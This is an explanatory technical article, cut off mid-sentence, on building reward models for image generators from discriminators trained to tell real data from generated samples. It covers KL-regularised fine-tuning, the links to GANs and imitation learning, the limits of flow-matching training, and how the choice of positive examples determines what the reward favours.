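# Reward Models Built from a Generative Model's Own Training Data

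## What a reward made from training data is

A generative model is a program that learns from a large collection of examples, such as images, music or text, to produce new ones of the same kind. In effect, it learns a probability distribution in which some outputs are common, some are rare, and most arrangements of pixels or words almost never appear. The examples also have a distribution, usually written q. Training moves the generator's distribution, p_base, towards q but does not fully reach it. For example, an image generator may regularly draw six-fingered hands even though the photographs it was trained on contain hardly any.

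Developers therefore tend to add a further round of training, in which they fine-tune the generator to raise its score from a reward model, a function r(x) that takes an output x and returns a number. Usually, annotators compare outputs, and the reward model learns to predict their verdicts. Developers can instead train a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell real examples from the generator's outputs, and use its score as the reward. This requires only real examples and the generator's own samples, with no human ratings. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes such a reward for image generators. The method, called Discriminator-Guided RL, uses reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by scoring what it does. It brought the generators closer to the data on most of the paper's measures.

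### Preference labels and what is in them

The standard ingredient of a reward model is the preference label, a person's judgement of which of two or more outputs is better. Developers ask people to choose, and not to write or draw the ideal output themselves, for practical reasons. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that ideal answers are prohibitively expensive to collect at scale and tiring to produce, while most people can pick the better of two. To turn choices into scores, the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

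P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any number into a probability. If output a scores one point more than output b, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person picks a. Training adjusts r to fit these probabilities to the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

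The labels cost less than written answers, but they are still expensive and noisy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, gathered agreement rates from early language-model projects. Annotators agreed with one another on 68% of comparisons in one project and 72% in another, and with the researchers running the study on 77% and 63%. Random choice would give 50%. Most such studies also recruited annotators from a narrow group, either from the United States alone or from the United States and Southeast Asia. Korbak and colleagues reasonably doubt that there is a single true preference for the reward model to learn.

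Preference labels also mix realism with taste, and this problem motivates a reward without labels. An annotator may pick one portrait over another because the rejected one had a melted ear or because the chosen one had warmer light. The label records the choice but not the reason, so a reward model trained on thousands of such labels learns a blend of realism and taste in unknown proportions. Beltran-Velez and colleagues observe that developers now use preference rewards to restore visual realism, coherent objects and physically correct motion, all of which the training data already contain. For that purpose the taste is unwanted, and it can pull the generator towards whatever annotators happen to find attractive. Taste is relevant when the aim is to please people, and Beltran-Velez and colleagues accept that genuinely subjective preferences still call for preference-based training.

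### Raising a reward without wrecking the generator

Training a generator only for the highest average reward fails badly, wherever the reward model comes from. Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible solution puts all of its probability on the single highest-scoring output, or splits it among the outputs tied for first place. This would happen even if the reward r captured human preferences perfectly, and nobody wants an image generator that produces only one picture, even if it is the best one.

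The remedy is KL-regularised reinforcement learning, which charges the generator for moving away from where it started. Write p for the distribution of the generator while fine-tuning is under way. The goal is to

maximise E_p[r(x)] − (1/λ) · KL(p ‖ p_base)

E_p[r(x)] is the average reward over the generator's current outputs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average over those same outputs of log(p(x)/p_base(x)). It is zero when p equals p_base and positive otherwise. The reward strength λ sets the exchange rate: a large λ makes departures cheap. (Much of the literature writes β for 1/λ.)

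This problem has an exact solution:

p∗(x) = p_base(x) · exp(λ r(x)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The base generator's probability for each output gets multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives

r(x) = (1/λ) · [log p∗(x) − log p_base(x) + log Z]

Put that into the objective. The terms in p_base cancel, and what remains is

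(1/λ) · [log Z − KL(p ‖ p∗)]

Z does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is p = p∗, which makes the divergence zero. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats this old proof for software agents and notes that it is mathematically the same as the argument behind variational inference, a standard technique in statistics. Korbak and colleagues accordingly read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the base generator as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

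Adding a constant to every reward does not change the ideal solution, because the constant cancels in the division by Z, just as it canceled in the Bradley–Terry formula. An output that has zero probability under the base generator keeps zero probability however high its reward, so in the ideal solution fine-tuning only reweights outputs the generator can already produce.

### Working backwards from the data

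Normally the reward comes first and p∗ follows from it. Beltran-Velez and colleagues run the calculation in the other direction: fix the distribution one would like to end up with, namely the data distribution q, and ask which reward leads there. Set λ = 1 and require p∗ = q:

p_base(x) · exp(r(x)) / Z = q(x)

exp(r(x)) = Z · q(x) / p_base(x)

r(x) = log(q(x) / p_base(x)) + log Z

The last term is a constant, so we can drop it. This leaves the log density ratio, which compares how common an output is in the data with how common it is among the generator's samples. An output twice as common in the data gets a reward of log 2, about 0.69, and one half as common gets −0.69.

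This reward measures how underrepresented an image is in the generator's output relative to the data, not how good the image is. An excellent photograph gets a reward of zero if the generator already makes it exactly as often as the data contain it, while a dull one gets a positive reward if the generator makes it too rarely. Human preference affects the reward only to the extent that it shaped q, for instance through people's choices about what to photograph and which photographs to keep.

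Nobody can compute the ratio directly, since no formula for q exists and the densities of image generators are unreliable too. But a discriminator can estimate it from samples alone, and the reason goes back to a short proof by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. Let D(x) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real. Training maximises the average of log D(x) over real examples plus the average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated ones. A particular x turns up among the real examples with density q(x) and among the generated ones with density p_base(x), so its contribution to the total is

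q(x) · log D(x) + p_base(x) · log(1 − D(x))

An expression of the form a·log y + b·log(1 − y) has slope a/y − b/(1 − y), which is zero at y = a/(a + b). The best discriminator is therefore

D(x) = q(x) / (q(x) + p_base(x))

Dividing D by 1 − D cancels their shared denominator and leaves q(x)/p_base(x). The logarithm of that ratio, log(D/(1 − D)), is the discriminator's logit, its score before the sigmoid is applied. So the logit of a perfectly trained discriminator is the reward from the derivation.

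This assumed equal numbers of real and generated examples. With N real and M generated, a becomes N·q(x), b becomes M·p_base(x), and the logit is log(q(x)/p_base(x)) + log(N/M). The extra term is the same for every x, so it doesn't change the optimum.

Like a preference model, the discriminator fits a logistic curve to yes-or-no data, but the data record whether a sample came from the collection rather than whether a person preferred it. The discriminator's logit has a natural scale, because using it as the reward at λ = 1 should reproduce the distribution of the training data. A preference reward has no such setting, so the developer has to find a tolerable λ by trial. The weak point of the argument is its assumption that the discriminator is perfectly trained. Goodfellow and colleagues proved their result for discriminators that can represent any function and have access to the true distributions.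 Real discriminators have finite networks and finite data, so the derivation holds only as well as their logits approximate the ratio.

### Two generators with known faults

Suppose 90% of hands in the training data are well formed, compared with 60% in the generator's samples. A set of 100 real and 100 generated images, each showing one hand, then contains 150 well-formed hands, of which 90 are real. The best discriminator therefore gives any well-formed hand a 0.6 probability of being real, and the logit is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Of the 50 malformed hands, 10 are real, so the probability is 0.2 and the logit is log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39.

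This discriminator is not very good at telling real images from generated ones. Calling every image with a well-formed hand real and every image with a malformed one generated is right for 65% of the images, and no other rule based on the hands does better. The discriminator still gives an exact reward, because the reward depends only on its probabilities, and those are correct. If there had been 200 generated images, the rewards would have been −0.29 and −2.08, each lower by 0.69, with the same gap between them.

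With λ = 1, the formula for the optimum changes the share of well-formed hands from 0.6 to 0.6 × e^0.41 = 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, and the share of malformed ones from 0.4 to 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. The generator now draws well-formed hands 90% of the time, which matches the data. Setting λ = 2 squares the multipliers, which gives 0.6 × 2.25 = 1.35 for well-formed hands and 0.4 × 0.0625 = 0.025 for malformed ones. After dividing by the sum, the share of well-formed hands is about 98%, which is higher than in the photographs, though few users would complain about that.

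The same arithmetic has a different effect when neither kind of output is flawed. Suppose indoor and outdoor scenes are equally common in the data, but the generator produces them 60/40. The rewards are log(0.5/0.6) = −0.18 for indoor scenes and log(0.5/0.4) = 0.22 for outdoor ones. With λ = 1, the generator returns to 50/50. With λ = 2, it produces them 40/60, which reverses the original error. With λ = 10, it produces outdoor scenes about 97% of the time, so indoor scenes nearly disappear even though they make up half the data.

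| Reward strength λ | Well-formed hands (data: 90%) | Outdoor scenes (data: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base generator) | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 45% |
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 98% | 60% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 84% |
| 10 | above 99.99% | 97% |

Both columns follow from one formula. Substituting the log density ratio into the optimum gives p_base · exp(λ · log(q/p_base)), which is p_base · (q/p_base)^λ, or

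p∗(x) ∝ q(x)^λ · p_base(x)^(1−λ)

This is a geometric mixture, a weighted average of the two distributions on a log scale. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) proves more generally that models aligned to the same reward at different KL strengths are all geometric mixtures of the reference model and any one aligned model. *DeRaDiff* (2026) extends the formula to diffusion models, which make images by removing noise in steps. When the aligned model is q itself, λ = 0 returns the base generator, λ = 1 returns the data, and values in between interpolate. When λ is above 1, the exponent on p_base is negative, so the formula divides by the base distribution and lowers the probability of outputs the generator used to make too often.

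Whether λ should exceed 1 depends on the fault being corrected. Overshooting moves malformed hands further in a direction most people would approve of, but it destroys variety in indoor scenes. Nothing in the reward distinguishes these cases, since both are ratios of frequencies, and a single λ applies to all of them. Anyone who sets λ above 1 therefore assumes that the generator's largest errors are mostly like the malformed hands. Beltran-Velez and colleagues, whose discriminator only approximates the ratio, compared several values and chose 10 as their default.

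Rescaling the reward can also change the optimum while λ stays fixed. In an appendix, Beltran-Velez and colleagues multiply the reward by 1/λ, which makes q the optimum for every λ. A reported λ therefore means little without the scale of the reward used with it.

### Where the idea comes from

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs) in 2014. Training alternates between a generator that produces fakes and a discriminator that tries to detect them, so that each improves against the other. The discriminator supplies the generator's training signal and isn't used after training. In the ideal case, the generator ends up matching the data, and the discriminator's output, D, is one half for every input. The logit of one half is zero, so using the logit as a reward would give every input a reward of zero.

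Inverse reinforcement learning, which is older, aims to find the reward itself. It starts with demonstrations by an expert, such as a skilled driver, and looks for a reward that would explain them, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem ill-defined because many different rewards explain the same behaviour equally well. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) sets out a correspondence with GANs, in which the expert's behaviour corresponds to the real samples, the learner to the generator, and the reward to the discriminator. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) shows that the correspondence is exact for one family of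 methods, provided that the generator's probabilities can be computed and the discriminator receives them as an input.

Ho and Ermon put the parallel into practice in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL, 2016). Their discriminator compares the expert's pairs of situation and action with the learner's, and the learner earns reward for confusing it. Both keep training until the learner visits situations and takes actions with the same frequencies as the expert. GAIL is a method for copying behaviour, and the reward is only a means to that end. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, does not fully class GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning because it does not recover the reward function. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator outputting 0.5 everywhere at the optimum, as in GANs.

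Their own method, AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, presented at a conference in 2018), gets round this by fixing the form of the discriminator:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)

Here f is a learned function and π is the learner's own probability of taking the action, which is known. The logit is f − log π. When the learner matches the expert, the logit still goes to zero but f does not, so f is the part to keep. Fu and colleagues then split f into a reward that depends only on the situation and a second term that absorbs effects specific to the environment. They prove that, in deterministic environments whose true reward also depends only on the situation, the first part recovers that reward up to a constant. In their experiments, AIRL imitated about as well as GAIL and did far better when the environment changed after the reward had been learned. AIRL therefore yields a reusable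 reward, but it relies on assumptions about what the reward can depend on.

The reward in the derivation above avoids the vanishing logit more simply. Beltran-Velez and colleagues train the discriminator once, against samples from the frozen base generator, and never update it, so the logit stays at log(q/p_base) however good the generator becomes. The KL penalty brings the process to a halt. At λ = 1, an output x receives a reward of log(q(x)/p_base(x)) and a penalty of log(p(x)/p_base(x)). The difference is log(q(x)/p(x)), the logit of an ideal discriminator trained against the *current* generator. In theory, the penalty therefore replaces the constant retraining of a GAN's discriminator and avoids the instability for which alternating training is notorious.

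Le Van Kiem, Simsekli and colleagues (2026) still use alternating training in *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, where they compress a slow text generator into a faster one. They update the discriminator four times for every generator update and use its logit, with the sign reversed, as a loss. They also needed a KL term to keep the new generator close to the old one. Without it, the variety of words in the output fell to almost nothing.

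A discriminator trained once gives a reward that can be stored, inspected and reused with a different λ or training algorithm. But the reward is not portable in Fu and colleagues' sense, because it is specific to the base generator's errors. If a second generator already draws 95% of its hands well, fine-tuning it at λ = 1 on the example's rewards of 0.41 and −1.39 raises that share to 99%, which is further from the data's 90% than before. This happens because the reward corrects a shortage of good hands that the second generator never had.

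## Whether a model can learn more from data it has already seen

The generator has already trained on the real examples, often for a million steps or more. Training a discriminator on the same examples seems redundant, since the generator had access to everything in them about hands and faces. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection in a general form. By the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, processing data can lose information but never add any. A reward model is a processed form of its training data, so it can't add information to that data. Sampling from the generator doesn't add any information about the real examples either.

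If the generator matched the data exactly, the log density ratio would be zero everywhere and fine-tuning would change nothing. The reward can therefore only correct errors that ordinary training left, which raises the question of why more ordinary training wouldn't correct them too. For image generators, Beltran-Velez and colleagues answer that the usual training loss is a poor proxy for what people notice in a picture, so a model can have a very low loss and still draw hands wrong.

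### What a matching loss measures

Most current image generators are diffusion models or the closely related flow models. To train one, take a real image X₁ and a noise image X₀ of the same size, and mix them:

X_t = t · X₁ + (1 − t) · X₀

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the real image. As t increases, the mixture changes at the rate X₁ − X₀, its velocity. A network v(x, t) receives the mixture and the time, and training minimises its squared error in predicting the velocity:

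E ‖v(X_t, t) − (X₁ − X₀)‖²

This method is called flow matching. Score matching, the version used in diffusion models, predicts a different quantity from which one can calculate the velocity. Many pairs of image and noise produce the same mixture but have different velocities, so the network's best prediction is their average velocity, v*(x, t). To make a new image, the sampler starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity v in small steps from t = 0 to t = 1. If v equals v* everywhere, the generated images have exactly the distribution q.

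During training, the network's inputs are mixtures of real images and noise, with distribution q_t at time t. During sampling, its inputs are produced by its own earlier steps and have distribution p_t. The two distributions match if the network is perfect and otherwise diverge. The training loss averages the error over q_t, so it gives almost no weight to errors at points that occur only during sampling.

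For now, let r(x) be a property scored from 0 to 1, such as whether a hand is well formed. A low training loss does not guarantee that r has nearly the same average over generated images as over real ones. Proposition 3.1 of Beltran-Velez and colleagues shows that, for any ε > 0, some velocity field has a mean squared distance from v* of at most ε at every time, but almost all its samples land where r is low.

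An example from their appendix shows how. Suppose the data are single numbers with a normal distribution, mean zero and a small standard deviation τ. The mixtures are then normal too, with standard deviation

ρ(t) = √(t²τ² + (1 − t)²)

Now add a small outward push of √ε · x/ρ(t) to the correct velocity. Under the training distribution, x/ρ(t) has a mean square of 1, so the mean squared error is exactly ε at every time. During sampling, however, each push moves the point outwards, which makes the next push larger. Solving the equation of motion gives a final standard deviation of τ multiplied by

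exp(√ε · ∫₀¹ dt/ρ(t))

For small τ, the integral is about log(2/τ), which grows without limit as τ shrinks. If the training error ε is 0.01, the typical velocity error is 0.1, compared with a true velocity of about 1 along most of the path. At this same training error, the generated numbers spread 1.7 times too widely when τ = 0.01 and ten times too widely when τ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The share within 2τ of zero falls from 95% to 76% in the first case and to 16% in the second.

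These figures also show how extreme the data must be for such a small error to do great damage. The general proof, which works for any sufficiently regular q, is even more contrived. It leaves the velocity correct except inside a thin moving shell, which collects the sampler's paths and carries them to a bad region. A thinner shell still catches the paths but reduces the training error, because fewer training points fall inside it. Nobody expects a trained network to contain such a shell, and Beltran-Velez and colleagues call the construction adversarial. The construction also depends on a deterministic sampler, an ordinary differential equation (ODE), and they do not know how far it extends to samplers that add noise at each step. Milder mismatches between training and sampling do occur in practice, and diffusion researchers have studied them for years as "exposure bias".

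### Why a well-formed face is a hard target

Proposition 3.2 gives a guarantee, but under a stronger assumption: the velocity error must be at most ε at every point and time, not just on average. It needs two further constants. L_v limits how quickly the correct velocity varies, so that points a distance d apart have velocities that differ by at most L_v · d. L_r limits the property r in the same way. Write p for the generator's output distribution. Then

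|E_p[r] − E_q[r]| ≤ ε · L_r · (e^(L_v) − 1)/L_v

If the correct sampler and the learned one start from the same noise, the distance y between them grows at a rate of at most ε + L_v · y, where ε is the new error and L_v · y is the effect of the existing distance. Since y starts at zero, it is at most ε(e^(L_v) − 1)/L_v by the end, and r changes by at most L_r for each unit of distance. The factor (e^(L_v) − 1)/L_v, which accounts for accumulated error, is 1.7 when L_v = 1 and 29 when L_v = 5.

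For the properties people care about, L_r is the larger worry. An image's average brightness changes very little when a few pixels change, so its L_r is small. Whether a face looks well formed can depend on a few pixels along the edge of an eye. If a change of size 0.01 in pixel space can take r from 1 to 0, then L_r is at least 100, and the same guarantee requires a velocity error 100 times smaller than if L_r were 1. Squared error also gives every pixel equal weight, although people pay more attention to eyes and fingers.

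The true gap may be far below the bound, so a weak guarantee does not prove that anything goes wrong. Beltran-Velez and colleagues therefore show that the dependence on L_r is unavoidable in general. Even when the noise and the data are both standard normal, they can construct a property with slope L and a velocity error of size ε that shifts the property's average by at least Lε/2, provided that Lε is below 1. The property is a triangular wave, and the error pushes every sample towards the nearest peak. A real network's errors probably point in many directions and partly cancel, so the damage should usually be smaller.

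Noise in the gradient also makes ε hard to reduce. Each training example contributes a signal proportional to v − v*, plus noise from the difference between that example's velocity and the average. As the network improves, the signal shrinks towards zero but the noise stays the same size. Averaging over n examples reduces the noise only by a factor of √n, so detecting an error one tenth as large takes about 100 times as many examples. Training can therefore level off well above the ε that Proposition 3.2 requires for a sharp property.

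Reinforcement learning avoids both problems in principle. It scores images that the generator actually made, and it moves the generator in whatever direction raises the score, without going through squared error on velocities. It also has a guarantee of its own. In KL-regularised reinforcement learning, the objective falls short of its maximum by KL(p ‖ p∗)/λ. If the reward is the ideal one, so that p∗ = q, Pinsker's inequality (a standard bound on differences in probability) gives

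|E_p[r] − E_q[r]| ≤ √(λ/2 · shortfall)

At λ = 1, a shortfall of 0.02 means that any property scored from 0 to 1, however sharp, is off by at most 0.1. But Beltran-Velez and colleagues describe this bound as generally loose, and it assumes that someone already has the ideal reward.

### Teaching the same thing with samples

Beltran-Velez and colleagues tested whether matching is the bottleneck using distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs. They improved a generator with reinforcement learning, then used an ordinary matching loss to train a copy of the original generator on the improved one's images. If matching could produce the same improvement as reinforcement learning, the student would perform as well as the teacher.

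The first experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open text-to-image model. The teacher trained on about 8,000 prompts to raise its score from ImageReward, a reward model built from human preferences. The student then trained on fresh images from the teacher for the same prompts until its ImageReward score stopped improving, after about 9,000 steps. By then it had processed roughly 50 times as many prompt–image pairs as the teacher had during fine-tuning, but its score was still well below the teacher's.

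The other test used a teacher trained with the discriminator reward, so it bears more directly on learning from data the model has already seen. The generator was REPA, an image model trained on ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million labelled photographs. Beltran-Velez and colleagues used the Fréchet distance (FD), which compares real and generated images by features extracted with a pretrained network; lower is better. Fine-tuning at λ = 1 had cut REPA's FD from 159 to 58 with DINOv2 features and from 6.5 to 2.1 with Inception features. The student's FD fell quickly at first, then levelled off well above the teacher's in all four feature spaces. The student trained for 900,000 steps on about 52 million images, over 150 times as many as the teacher's reinforcement learning used. Its training took about 4,050 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 190 for the teacher's reinforcement learning.

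Neither a shortage of examples nor a lack of capacity can easily explain this. The student had a practically endless supply of examples, and the teacher produces such images with the same architecture. Poor training settings could still be the cause, although other learning rates and schedules for refreshing the images did no better. The student did improve early on, so matching recovered part of the gain from samples alone.

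Neither test shows whether reinforcement learning helped because it scores the generator on its own samples or because of how the reward measures errors. The discriminator in the REPA test uses features from a frozen encoder, a pretrained network that stays unchanged. Beltran-Velez and colleagues found that a discriminator trained without pretrained features gave the worst results, so they concede that much of the benefit may come from the encoder's way of comparing images.

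The encoder also weakens the original objection, because the data processing inequality applies to information from the training examples, and a pretrained encoder adds what it learned elsewhere. The reward comes partly from the data and partly from a network that had already learned which differences between images matter. Access to an encoder doesn't fully explain the improvement, though. REPA had used features from a smaller DINOv2 model in its original training and still improved a great deal, so how the encoder is used also seems to matter.

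Matching and reinforcement learning also overlap. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that many reward-based fine-tuning methods amount to score matching against a target shifted by the reward. Adjoint matching, the algorithm that Beltran-Velez and colleagues use, also minimises a squared error on velocities, but along the generator's own paths and with targets taken from the gradient of the reward. If Beltran-Velez and colleagues are right, the problem with ordinary training is where it measures errors and which targets it uses, not that it uses regression.

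### The parallel argument for language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its basic training raises the probability of the real next token given the real text so far. Sun and van der Schaar treat this as a decision problem in which the text so far is the situation and the next token is the action. In these terms, supervised training on demonstrations is behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. A known weakness of behaviour cloning is that a model that writes an odd token must continue from text unlike any in its training data, where further errors are more likely. The usual remedy is to let the model produce whole outputs and give it feedback on them.

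The training loss gives a stronger guarantee for text than for images. Added up over a whole text, it equals KL(q ‖ p) plus a constant, so by Pinsker's inequality, a small enough loss guarantees small errors in every property. But even an excess loss of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens. The inequality then allows a difference of up to √5 in a quantity that can differ by at most 1, so it guarantees nothing.

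Swamy and colleagues doubt that compounding errors explain why reinforcement learning helps language models. In robotics, a learner can practice on its own mistakes and learn to recover from them. A car that has drifted can steer back, but a language model can only append tokens, so it cannot take back a bad one. This reason for doubt is weaker for models that reason at length, which can write a correction after a mistake, though they still cannot remove it.

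They also asked when a reward model could be worth having. If the reward model and the generator can express exactly the same functions and optimisation is perfect, training a reward model on preference labels and then optimising against it gives the same result as fitting the generator to the labels directly. A related theorem concerns SPIN, which trains a language model to favour written demonstrations over its own answers. In a linear version of SPIN, the expected update is identical to that of plain supervised training, because the model's probabilities always add up to one and pushing down all of its own samples equally therefore has no effect on average. Comparing real examples with generated ones is thus not enough by itself to gain anything over supervised training. The theorem covers only the linear version, so it doesn't apply to a discriminator's logistic loss.

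In practice, reward models did help. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models to summarise text using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a generator to pairs of better and worse answers. In the offline version, the pairs came from a human-labelled dataset. In the online version, the generator wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model trained on the same dataset ranked them, and the best and worst formed the new pair. With the same starting model, optimiser and settings, the online version won more comparisons judged by GPT-4o. A round of online training, with no new human labels, also improved a model already trained offline.

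Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations. One was that extra samples make the optimisation easier, but nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result. Another was that offline training is worse at keeping the generator close to its starting model. They accept that this contributes to the gap but doubt that it is the whole explanation, partly because a gap appeared even with the same regularisation in both versions. The explanation that held up best is that judging is often easier than generating. In their example of a maze, recognising a good route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas producing one requires choosing the right direction at every junction. If the rule for judging is simple, a limited dataset may be enough to learn it, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among generators that do well by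 some simple rule. The learner gains no new information but makes better use of what it has.

Part of their evidence for this is that reward models much smaller than the generator picked out good summaries almost as well as reward models of the generator's size. This evidence is suggestive at best, and they claim only to have found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. The experiments also covered only one task and used preference labels rather than a discriminator trained on real and generated examples.

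The argument carries over to a discriminator only if the log density ratio is simple. The ratio can be simple even though q and p_base are both enormously complicated, because whatever they share cancels. If a generator is right about everything except hands, the ideal reward depends only on the hands. The discriminator that Beltran-Velez and colleagues use by default is consistent with this, since for each class of image it is a linear function of the encoder's features, although most of the simplification comes from the encoder.

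### When such a reward is worth trying

The method works best on faults that are common in the generator's samples and rare in the training data. A developer can check this by looking through a few hundred examples of each. If users complain about something equally common in both, such as dull lighting, the ratio will not correct it, and preference labels or different data would be a better choice. The generator must also avoid the fault some of the time, since fine-tuning mostly reweights what it can already produce.

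Before adding a reward, it makes sense to continue ordinary training, which is simpler, and see whether the fault keeps getting rarer. A reward is easier to justify once progress has stalled on a fault that people spot at a glance. Developers should check for the fault with the sampling settings they intend to use, because these can affect how much is left for the reward to correct. Classifier-free guidance, which pushes outputs towards the requested class or prompt, brought the base generators of Beltran-Velez and colleagues much closer to the data and left the reward less to correct.

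The method also needs an encoder whose features capture the fault. One low-compute test is to train a linear discriminator on those features and look at the generated images it scores lowest. If most of them are malformed, the reward detects something useful. High accuracy alone is weak evidence, because a discriminator can separate real images from generated ones by artefacts that people wouldn't notice. For REPA, training the discriminator took between 24 and 48 GPU-hours and each fine-tuning run took about 190, compared with 1,646 for the original training, which used somewhat older hardware.

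## Choosing the examples the reward will favour

If a generator matched its training data perfectly, a discriminator reward would rate all its images the same, although people would still like some more than others. A reward that compares the generator with its full training set therefore reflects human preferences only where people happen to dislike the generator's errors.

Images that resemble the training data are often the ones people prefer. Beltran-Velez and colleagues scored their fine-tuned generators with four reward models that were trained on human comparisons and not used in the fine-tuning, and all four scores rose for every generator. Malformed animals are rare in photographs and unpopular with annotators, so removing them improves the images by both standards. However, the test used λ = 10, which pushes a generator beyond matching the data, so part of the gain may come from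 exaggerating whatever photographs have in common.

A developer who wants the reward to reflect more preference than that has to change the positive set, the examples the discriminator learns to score highly.

### Selection and correction

Suppose an editor picks some photographs from the training data, and a developer trains the discriminator to tell these from the generator's samples. Write s for the distribution of the picked photographs. The ideal logit is now log(s/p_base), and multiplying and dividing by q inside the logarithm splits it in two:

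log(s(x)/p_base(x)) = log(s(x)/q(x)) + log(q(x)/p_base(x))

The q/p_base part is the reward from the full training set, which corrects the generator's errors. The s/q part measures selection, meaning how much more common an image is among the editor's picks than in the data as a whole. Selection does not depend on the generator, so it remains even when the generator has no errors.

For example, suppose sharp images make up 90% of the picks, 30% of the data and 20% of the generator's samples. A sharp image then gets a reward of log(0.9/0.2) = 1.50, of which log(0.9/0.3) = 1.10 is selection and log(0.3/0.2) = 0.41 is correction (the sum is off by 0.01 because of rounding). A blurred image gets −2.08, of which −1.95 is selection and −0.13 is correction. Most of the reward comes from the editor's selection. At λ = 1, it raises the share of sharp images from 20% to 90%, whereas a reward from the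 full training set would raise it only to 30%.

The selection part also has a plain meaning. If the editor keeps image x with probability a(x) and keeps a share A of the whole collection, then s(x) = q(x) · a(x)/A, and

log(s(x)/q(x)) = log a(x) − log A

Since log A is the same for every image, the selection part is, up to a constant, the logarithm of the chance that the editor keeps the image. In the example, the editor is 21 times as likely to keep a sharp image as a blurred one. So data contain preferences to the extent that somebody chose what to keep. A discriminator can recover those choices if it can compare the data with less heavily filtered material.

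The reward model learns every pattern in the choices, including ones the editor never intended. If landscapes are 60% of the picks but 10% of the data, every landscape gets a bonus of log 6 = 1.79, which is more than the 1.10 for sharpness. The generator may then add mountain backgrounds to images of other subjects. The usual protection is to compare images made for the same prompts or classes, so that differences in subject cancel.

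Selection and correction enter the logit with equal weight, but a developer could train a separate discriminator for each and multiply the selection logit by a number α before adding the two logits. At λ = 1, the optimum is then proportional to q(x)^(1−α) · s(x)^α. With α = 0.5, the generator in the example would produce 66% sharp images, between the data's 30% and the editor's 90%. Beltran-Velez and colleagues instead correct the generator with the full training set first, then fine-tune it on an ordinary preference reward.

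### Where the positives come from

Using the full training set as examples adds the least new human judgement. ImageNet's photographs were chosen because they show a particular dog breed or vehicle, not for their beauty. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Preference Labels Fall Short* that real images still carry human judgement, because people took, selected and curated them. That is true, but a generator trained on well-composed photographs already composes most of its pictures well, so the reward can add little of that judgement.

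Picking a small set of examples by hand makes explicit what the reward will favour. In *Fake it till You Make it*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model called GAN-RM with only 500 positive images, which they call "Preference Proxy Data", and no preference labels of their own. The positives can stand for almost anything. For video they used 500 clips from a stock-footage library, and for safety they used images with harmless content. They warn that low-quality positives may degrade the reward. A discriminator able to memorise all 500 examples would also reward those images and nothing else, so the method relies on pretrained image features and a small network on top of them to generalise.

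The 500 images for general quality came from *JourneyDB* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of roughly 4.7 million images collected from the public chat channel of Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Users there type a prompt, receive several images, and select the one they prefer for enlargement. Sun and colleagues do not state that they kept only enlarged images, but every image in the dataset exceeds 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which would be consistent with that. The positives are therefore outputs of another generator, probably a better one than the open models that Liu and colleagues wanted to improve. Users had probably already selected many of these images, so GAN-RM probably still relies on human choices even though it needs no new preference labels.

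Choosing professional photographs also involves human judgement, though it seems less tied to votes. Chen and colleagues started with photographs from HPDv3, a preference dataset whose developers had collected them from photography platforms and filtered them by aesthetic criteria. They kept those with above-average colourfulness, ranked these by PickScore, a reward model trained on human votes, and used the top 512. The selection therefore depends on a model of human preference, even though nobody labelled pairs of images for it. PickScore is also one of the measures on which they report success, so that result is partly circular.

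Another option is to take the positives from a stronger generator. To improve Stable Diffusion 3, *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen-Image to generate eight reference images for each prompt. This guarantees that positives and negatives show the same subjects, and the supply is unlimited. In the formula, s is now the stronger model's distribution, so the selection part contains everything that separates that model from the original data, including the effects of its developers' preference training and its characteristic faults. Mao and colleagues also used reference sets in distinct artistic styles, and the generator moved towards whichever style they supplied. The reward therefore favours whatever is common among the positives, whether or not it reflects quality.

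Mao and colleagues also found that existing reward models gave low scores to many of their high-quality reference images. They attribute the low scores to the reward models, which they found to be biased towards features such as oversaturated colours. This is a good argument for choosing positives without using the same reward models, which Chen and colleagues partly relied on to choose their photographs.

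Data that already carry votes bring in the most direct human choice. The arithmetic is simple if each vote is between two random outputs of the generator. Let W(x) be the probability that x beats a random rival. The winners then have the distribution

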